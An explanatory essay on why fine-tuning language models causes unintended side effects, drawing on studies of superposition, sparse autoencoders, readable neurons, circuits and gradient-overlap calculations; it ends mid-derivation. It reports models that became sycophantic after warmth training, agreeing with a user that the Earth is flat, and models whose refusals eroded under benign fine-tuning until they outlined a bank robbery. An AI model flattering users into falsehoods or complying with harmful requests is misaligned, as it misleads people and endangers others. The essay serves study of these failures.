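# Why fine-tuning has side effects that are hard to predict, and what knowing a model's internal structure adds

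## Fine-tuning and the parts of a model it changes

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, on a smaller set of examples or rewards, to change its behaviour. Developers fine-tune language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to give them a house style, a specialist skill or a particular manner with customers. This costs far less than training a new model from scratch. Fine-tuning usually achieves what the developer wanted, but it often also has side effects, which are changes in behaviour that nobody intended.

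Fine-tuning can have side effects with no visible connection to the training examples. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep every fact. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. The models became warmer but gave more wrong answers on every test: 8.6 percentage points more on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The range in the abstract is 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on questions asked without any added context was 7.43 points, from original error rates of 4% to 35%. When the user also stated a mistaken belief, the gap between the warm and original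 models grew to 11 points. In the study's illustration, a warm model sympathizes with a user who feels low and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Fine-tuning on its own does not explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would mostly have seen nothing wrong. Instructing an unmodified model to be warm also made it less accurate, though the loss was smaller and less consistent. That suggests the link between warmth and agreement was already in the models, and that fine-tuning strengthened it.

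In an older example, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers could weaken chat models' trained refusals of harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), reports the same weakness in later models. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions, 84 of which complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the originals. One original model declined to explain how to rob a bank. It began to set out a plan after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, but still declined after the same amount of training on school mathematics. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training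 on as few as 100 Alpaca examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to 59.6% in a model that had received extra safety training, while its other recently learned skills declined much less.

Some of the measured losses may be artefacts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the set-up shifted the safety results by surprising amounts. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single character too, and an automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. This error cannot account for what Cao and colleagues saw, because their judges put incoherent text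 in a separate category, and two judges from different model families agreed on 98.7% of the answers from most of the fine-tuned models. But their results also varied by chance, since changing only the random seed moved the rate of harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

The warm models still refused harmful requests at about the same rate as before, possibly because their training data included refusals. Harmless training damaged accuracy in one study and refusals in the other, and the developer's goal did not indicate which it would be in either case.

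### What a model computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It generates an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with the input.

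Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector, often several thousand numbers long, known as the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. A layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The hidden units of the feed-forward part are the neurons. In the simplest design, neuron $j$ reads the residual stream $x$ and computes one activation,

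$$a_j = \phi(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $\phi$ is a function that turns negative values into zero or something close to it. The neuron then adds $a_j v_j$ to the residual stream. The weights in $w_j$ and $b_j$ settle which inputs make the neuron respond, and those in $v_j$ settle what it contributes when it does. Training can alter any of them.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give. A loss measures how far the model is from giving them. Qi and colleagues write the aim as a search for the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

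$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $s_i$ for the standing instructions in example $i$, $u_i$ for the user's message and $a_i$ for the wanted answer. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and an answer at one in a hundred adds about 4.6, so improbable answers pull hardest.

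Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates, for every weight it may change, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. These slopes, one for each weight, make up the gradient. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss measures only how probable the model makes the wanted answers, so a step that makes replies warmer and medical answers worse counts as an improvement as long as the warm replies in the batch become more probable.

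Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model generates answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a side effect of this method. The company had rewarded its models for playing a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company later examined, that reward unintentionally favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as creature metaphors became more common there, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI also used some model-written answers in later supervised training, which reinforced the habit. The habit was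 harmless, but OpenAI took several model releases to trace it.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable change to chosen weight matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant.) A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, which Ibrahim and colleagues used, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in its place, or 0.4%.

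Even so small a change can have many side effects, because a low-rank change still acts on every input that passes through the matrix. Four of the five warm models were trained with LoRA and the fifth with full fine-tuning, and accuracy fell in all five. The method does seem to affect the size of the damage. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, two models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on instruction data, more than the same models did after LoRA.

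In all these methods, the developer specifies examples or rewards, and the gradient determines which internal parts change to fit them. A LoRA user does choose which matrices to adapt, but this doesn't select particular concepts, because each matrix serves a great many at once. More generally, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

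### Concepts as directions

To study those internal parts, researchers need a way to find concepts among the activations. They usually assume that a model represents many concepts as directions in the space of activations. Suppose a toy model has only two activations per token, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents "this is about money". To measure how strongly the concept is present, researchers multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add the results. Activations of (3, 4) give 5, so the concept is strongly present. Activations of (4, −3) give 0, so the concept is absent even though the first activation is larger than before, because the result depends on both activations together.

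Cao and colleagues found such a direction for harmfulness. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to the residual stream at the end of 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. The probe separated other harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly. It still did so when they applied it unchanged, at the same position, to the 138 fine-tuned models, even those that had begun to comply with most harmful requests. So those models had kept the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which their refusal rates could not have shown.

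A feature is a direction in activation space, or a single neuron, that represents a concept. Single neurons would be more convenient to study, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating such mixtures. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as the sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is called a latent and has a direction $d_i$ of its own. The autoencoder first computes how active each latent is and then rebuilds the activations from them:

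$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\ e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $e_i$, $c_i$ and $b$ are numbers that the autoencoder learns along with the directions. Its training penalises both the error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total activity of the latents. The second penalty leaves most latents at zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 were active at a time. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek text and in photographs, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

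That a latent responds to a concept does not prove that the model uses it. Steering is one test. Researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations,

$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

and watch what the model does. Templeton and colleagues had found a latent that was active on computer functions that add numbers. They forced it to five times its highest normal value while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model gave the output as 3 instead of 2, and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

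In ablation, researchers switch off a neuron, or remove a direction from the activations, and see what depends on it. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set the active latents to zero one at a time. The model's preference for the correct answer, Sacramento, over Albany depended most on latents for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was about the team's biggest rival instead, switching off the California latent made little difference, as one would expect. They admit that the example is "somewhat cherry-picked". It also shows that reading activations without intervening can be misleading, since only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten that mattered most to the answer.

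These dictionaries are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) argues for reading neurons directly instead of training a second network, because neurons are the model's own parts and researchers can remove them to test what they do. However, a single neuron can mix several meanings.

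### Two claims about side effects

People who study fine-tuning often claim both that developers need knowledge of a model's internals to predict side effects (the necessity claim) and that this knowledge is enough to predict or avoid them (the sufficiency claim). Either claim could be true without the other.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether predicting side effects requires knowing a model's internal structure. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model separately on nine datasets and scored each version on ten tasks. Training on mathematics cut its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of product reviews from 63.6% to 46.1%. Training on code improved its mathematics, but training on mathematics did not improve its code. Similarity of subject was a poor guide to such effects, but the length of the training answers and the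 balance between their labels explained a good part of them, and both can be measured without examining the model's internals. Cao and colleagues also found a pattern that can be identified without the internals. General instruction data usually weakened refusals, while mathematics and medical questions did not. The pattern failed for one model, in which training on mathematics raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. However, both groups noticed these patterns after training, whereas a forecast must be made before training.

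The examples of steering and ablation show that researchers can find a concept in a finished model and change what the model does with it. This is not enough to predict the side effects of fine-tuning, because a developer also needs to know which features a particular set of training examples will change and which behaviours depend on those features. Even a correct prediction would not by itself show the developer how to prevent a side effect. A restriction on training might also prevent a side effect that nobody had predicted.

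## How concepts are spread over neurons

Whether training can change one concept without affecting others depends partly on how the model stores them. Whether a neuron serves only one concept is a separate question from whether a concept is stored in only one neuron, though people often conflate the two when discussing whether neurons are "clean". Even if every neuron in a model were easy to describe, the model might still need hundreds of them to produce a single fact.

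A model might complete "The capital of France is" using three neurons, one for France, one for capital cities and one for Paris. Each neuron's role would be easy to describe, but a developer who wanted to change only this fact by further training would have no neuron to change that is used only for this fact. The France neuron also helps with questions about French wine, and the capitals neuron with questions about Japan. If the fact had its own neuron, training could in principle change only that neuron. Fine-tuning without side effects therefore depends mostly on whether a concept has parts of the model to itself, while readable neurons help developers see what training has changed.

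### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers first looked for concepts in single neurons, and in image models they found some, such as neurons that detect curves. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Single neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model in 2020. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that real language models have both neurons that respond to one concept and neurons that respond to several. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

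Superposition became the leading explanation, largely because of the small networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built to demonstrate it. With more features than dimensions, some of their directions have to overlap. Let $f_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one, and let $a_i$ be how active that feature is on a given token. (The letter $a$ stood for a neuron's activation earlier; here it belongs to a feature.) The activations are then the sum

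$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j .$$

A later layer or a researcher who measures feature $i$ along its direction, as in the money example, gets

$$f_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j).$$

The first term is the signal. The other terms are interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $f_i$. The overlap $f_i \cdot f_j$ is 0 when the two directions are at right angles, 1 when they coincide, and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart.

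A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $m$. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the squared overlaps among $d$ such directions must add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap (the root mean square) is at least 0.016. An overlap that small matters little for one pair, but interference adds up. If 300 other features are active at strength 1, and their overlaps have random signs, the typical interference is about 0.27, against a signal of 1.

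The harm from overlap between features depends on how many of them are active together. Most concepts are absent from most text. Few tokens, for example, relate to Kobe Bryant or the Golden Gate Bridge. Sparse concepts like these can share dimensions with little interference because their features are rarely active at the same time.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features stored in one number. Each feature is independently active (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The model stores the difference $h = a_1 - a_2$, so a positive $h$ means the first feature is active and a negative $h$ means the second is. This reading fails only when both are active and cancel, which gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$ over the two features. If the model instead stored the first feature perfectly and always read the second as absent, the error would be $p$. For features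 that are active one time in a hundred, sharing gives an error of 0.0002 and not sharing gives 0.01, fifty times as much. Above $p = 1/2$, sharing is worse. Sharing also needs a nonlinear step that treats positive and negative values differently. The best purely linear read-out leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

### What the toy models showed

That sharing would pay does not mean that training finds it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with small networks and made-up data. Each input $x$ was a list of feature values. Each value was zero with some fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into fewer numbers, $h$, and then rebuild it:

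$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction the network has learned for feature $i$, so a researcher can look at the columns to see how the features are arranged. The loss was the squared error between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features the experimenters had labelled important.

How the network arranged five features in two dimensions depended on their sparsity. When features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

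In the pentagon, with directions of length one, neighbouring features overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. If one feature is active at full strength, its two neighbours each read 0.31. A small negative bias $b$ can cancel these readings, though it also lowers the active feature's own reading. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so only the active feature has a nonzero output. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active, its reading is 0.62. The same bias removes only half of that, so the network wrongly represents the feature as present.

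For a version of the network without ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss, up to constants, as

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this linear network it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. ReLU changes the balance, because negative interference costs nothing when only one feature is active, and with sparse data that is the usual case. The change from one arrangement to another is abrupt. As sparsity and importance vary, an extra feature switches sharply between being ignored, sharing a dimension and having one of its own.

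These results showed that superposition can arise in trained networks under fairly natural conditions, but not that it explains the odd neurons in large models. The experimenters chose the features, made them independent and sparse, and gave the network too few dimensions to represent each one separately. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

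A polysemantic neuron does not prove that there is superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample that starts with two features and two neurons, one for each feature. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each neuron responds to both features and so looks polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other. The features look mixed only because the researcher reads along the neuron axes instead of the feature directions.

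There is still some reason to expect features to line up with neurons, because the function $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call axes that are special in this way a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its individual entries need not mean anything.

### The 2026 case for readable neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped make polysemantic neurons famous, argued that the field had misread them. The argument appears in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and bases it partly on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model.

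The audit counts neuron "poles". In many current models a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream, one of which works as a gate,

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x),$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats the two sides as separate detectors. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet make sense of 2% to 4%. Anthropic's 2023 raters had given the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project in the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the difference comes from better tools, so the figures do not measure a change in the models alone.

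Cammarata's explanation for the remaining mixtures is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's original response extends to related things during training. One neuron first responded to the letter pair "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might well call it an arbitrary mixture. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and cars have in common. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence, with later architectural improvements but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved version. Smaller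 versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds, but their neurons did not combine unrelated things.

If this is right, a neuron's uses are mostly related to one another, which would make it easier to guess what else a change to the neuron might affect. However, Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as "one thing".

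Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test the idea more systematically in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They first tested how many neurons the model needs by switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of the influence came from extreme activations, above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

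The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons had driven them and which later neurons used the output. They called each group a "mode". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. One neuron mostly concerns Colorado but also has a rare mode that concerns tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and Tigges and colleagues tested how good the descriptions were. A judge model that had only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is fairly easy because random text is seldom on a similar subject. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair. A model could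 also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic, and their results are strongest for strong activations.

Both studies start largely from what makes a neuron respond. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what a neuron contributes. Because a neuron always adds the same vector, larger or smaller, *Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes it as a steering vector that the context switches on. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and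 its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to output "John", both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic because it activates on unrelated topics, and an automated description of when it activates does not mention John. But it has the same simple effect on the output in both cases.

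The qualification "at once" matters for fine-tuning. The neuron passes the test because it never has to help produce the password cracker's name and the evangelist's on the same token, but the model still uses it for both facts. Training the model to name a different author for the Gospel might weaken this neuron's "John", and the model could then get worse at naming the password cracker too. Nobody has reported this particular side effect, but the neuron's readable output doesn't rule it out.

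### Objections to the readable-neuron studies

Several researchers doubt that the evidence supports such a broad conclusion. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His estimate could be right even if most neurons can be described briefly, because a label such as "Colorado" leaves out nearly everything about how the neuron interacts with the rest of the network.

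*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more specific objection. It argues that how interpretable a neuron looks depends on the prompts and documents researchers test it on. A neuron that has one meaning in ordinary web text may do something else in other kinds of text. The post proposes testing neurons on gibberish, system prompts, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and prompts with new patterns that the model must learn on the spot. The objection matters for side effects because they tend to appear on inputs that nobody thought to check. A description of a neuron that is 95% accurate on common text could miss the use that fine-tuning disturbs. The post offers no measurements, so it is still an open question whether descriptions fail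 on such text.

Another LessWrong contributor, inneratom-ai (2026), also questions the 92.2% figure in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, because it leaves out the shared expert, a feed-forward block that processes every token whatever the router decides. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert untouched. When the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. A better selection method, which ranks all the neurons together, keeps 12%, still a small minority, for the same rise in loss.

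The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on the token's identity.

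### How many neurons a concept needs

The most direct evidence on whether a concept has dedicated neurons comes from circuits, the small sets of internal parts that carry out a particular task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do", even though the plural noun "managers" is closer to the verb.

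The researchers estimated how much each neuron affected the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the neurons with the largest effects and set the others to their average activation. If the preference survived, the chosen neurons were enough for the task. They then removed only the chosen neurons to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons, with a neuron counted separately at each token position, came close to passing both tests perfectly.

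Circuits built from the latents of sparse autoencoders were no smaller than circuits built from neurons, even though researchers had turned to autoencoders because they believed neurons were too tangled for such work. The result depended on how effects were estimated and on which values from the feed-forward part were used. With an older estimation method, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of latents, and a newer method closed the gap. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the feed-forward part, after its neurons' contributions have been added together. Circuits made from those outputs were about 100 times larger, as expected if the neuron axes are special and the axes of the residual stream are not.

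Two hundred neurons is a very small share of the model's roughly 459,000, but it still means that verb agreement is not located in one place. Arora and colleagues found the same with facts. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, small sets of neurons, rather than single neurons, carried the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state. Steering those sets changed the answer.

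Shone and Dunlap reached a similar result by trying to make models forget facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, like the imaginary neurons for France and capital cities. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable.

How this changes with a model's size is less clear. In 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, inneratom-ai measured the share of neurons a model must keep on each token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no separate experts. The share fell with size in all four dense families. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons in Gemma 3 grew 36-fold over the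 same range, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

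So a large model can be sparser than a small one and still use far more neurons for each token. These counts cover everything that goes into predicting a token, including grammar, topic and style, so they don't measure neurons per concept. A larger model probably tracks more of each, and its additional neurons might also be finer-grained, as in Cammarata's larger image models. inneratom-ai did not test whether the neurons have clear meanings; a study of that is still to come.

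Concepts can spread over neurons for two reasons, called composition and superposition in an earlier note from Anthropic. In composition, the model combines reusable parts that each have their own meaning, such as France and capital cities. In superposition, unrelated concepts share dimensions because they seldom occur together. The 2026 studies are mostly an argument against superposition as the cause of strange-looking neurons. That argument doesn't apply to composition, which the work on circuits and facts supports. Neurons can therefore be readable while concepts remain distributed, and on present evidence this seems to be usual in language models, at least for common text and strong activations.

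Neurons can interfere with one another even when each has a clear meaning. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which all write into a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. A weight update can have side effects through these overlaps as well as through shared neurons. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard the stray connections created by overlap as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to an account of the whole model. Tracing a circuit shows which neurons matter for one kind of sentence, but predicting side effects also requires knowing what else those neurons do.

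## How one weight update reaches unrelated behaviour

For a single small training step, one short calculation covers side effects through shared neurons as well as those through overlapping directions.

Take one weight matrix $W$, which receives a vector of activations $h$ and outputs $Wh$. Let $d$ be the gradient of the loss at that output, with one slope for each output number. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ affects only output $i$, in proportion to $h_j$, so its own slope is $d_i h_j$. Gradient descent therefore changes the whole matrix by

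$$\Delta W = -\eta\, d\, h^{\top},$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

On a different input the matrix receives other activations, $h'$, and the step changes its output there by $-\eta\, d\,(h \cdot h')$. Suppose a developer cares about some number $s$ that the model computes on this second input, such as the log-probability of the right answer to a medical question. If $d'$ holds the slopes of $s$ at the matrix's output, then $s$ changes by approximately

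$$\Delta s = -\eta\,(d \cdot d')(h \cdot h').$$

The factor $h \cdot h'$ is large when the two inputs produce similar activations at this point in the model, and $d \cdot d'$ is large when the two behaviours depend on the matrix's output in similar ways. A side effect requires both, so if two inputs produce similar activations but their answers depend on perpendicular directions of the output, the step does not change the second answer. The "John" neuron meets both conditions because it is active for both the evangelist and the password cracker, and it makes the same name more likely in each case.

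A language model has many weight matrices and processes many tokens, so the full first-order effect is a sum of such products over all matrices and all pairs of token positions. Products with opposite signs can cancel. A program can compute the sum from activations and slopes alone, so a developer can estimate a step's effect on a chosen behaviour without interpreting any neurons. The calculation doesn't identify which behaviours to check, but readable features might help with that.

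LoRA changes the formula slightly. Implementations usually start with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so the first step changes only $B$, and the overlap $h \cdot h'$ becomes $(Ah) \cdot (Ah')$. Projecting activations into a few random dimensions preserves their overlaps on average but adds noise. At rank 8, if $A$ preserves lengths on average, two perpendicular unit vectors typically end up with an overlap of about 0.35, positive or negative. A LoRA step on one input can therefore affect behaviour on another that a full fine-tuning step would have left unchanged. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, LoRA still damaged refusals less than full fine-tuning did, so this noise evidently doesn't determine the outcome.

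### Three concepts in two dimensions

A side effect can be unavoidable even in a very small case. Let three concepts share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

A later part of the model computes a score $w \cdot x$ from the activations $x$ and a weight vector $w$. A developer wants the score to rise by 1 when only the first concept is active, and to stay the same when only the second or only the third is active.

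The smallest change that produces this rise is $\Delta w = (1, 0)$, and gradient descent on $f_1$ moves in that direction. The score on $f_2$ then changes by $1 \times (-0.5) + 0 \times 0.866 = -0.5$, and the score on $f_3$ also falls by 0.5, although neither concept appeared in the training example.

To protect $f_2$, the developer needs a change $\Delta w$ that gives 1 on $f_1$ and 0 on $f_2$. The requirement on $f_1$ fixes the first entry of $\Delta w$ at 1. If the second entry is $t$, the requirement on $f_2$ is $-0.5 + 0.866\,t = 0$, so $t = 0.577$. The change $(1, 0.577)$ leaves $f_2$ as it was, but it gives $-0.5 - 0.866 \times 0.577 = -1$ on $f_3$.

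| Change to the weights | Effect on $f_1$ | Effect on $f_2$ | Effect on $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the smallest | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0.577), protects $f_2$ | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, −0.577), protects $f_3$ | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0), with three perpendicular directions | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The three directions add up to zero, so the three changes do too. A rise of 1 on $f_1$ therefore lowers the other two by a total of 1. A developer who knows the directions can choose how to split this decrease between $f_2$ and $f_3$, but cannot avoid it while the score is linear. If $f_2$ is kept unchanged, $f_3$ falls by as much as $f_1$ rises. With a third dimension and perpendicular directions, there is no side effect.

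The same limit holds in larger spaces. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a developer can freely set the changes on at most 4,096 independent directions, and these determine the changes on all other features. Editing and constrained training methods that use projections to protect chosen features are subject to this limit. With a million features spread as evenly as possible, an unprotected step that raises one score by 1 would typically change each of the others by only about 0.016.

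If the model passes the scores through ReLU, a non-linear function that sets negative values to zero, a further fall in the scores on $f_2$ and $f_3$ doesn't change the output when they are already at or below zero. But lowering the score on $f_1$ by 1 raises the other two by 0.5 each, which may lift them above zero, so training a model to suppress one concept can switch on others.

### From one layer to a whole prediction

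Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used the same kind of calculation to study how the probabilities of a language model's possible answers change during fine-tuning. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the derivation in full. If a model takes one step on an example $(x_u, y_u)$, its log-probabilities on another input $x_o$ change by

$$\Delta \log p(x_o) = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

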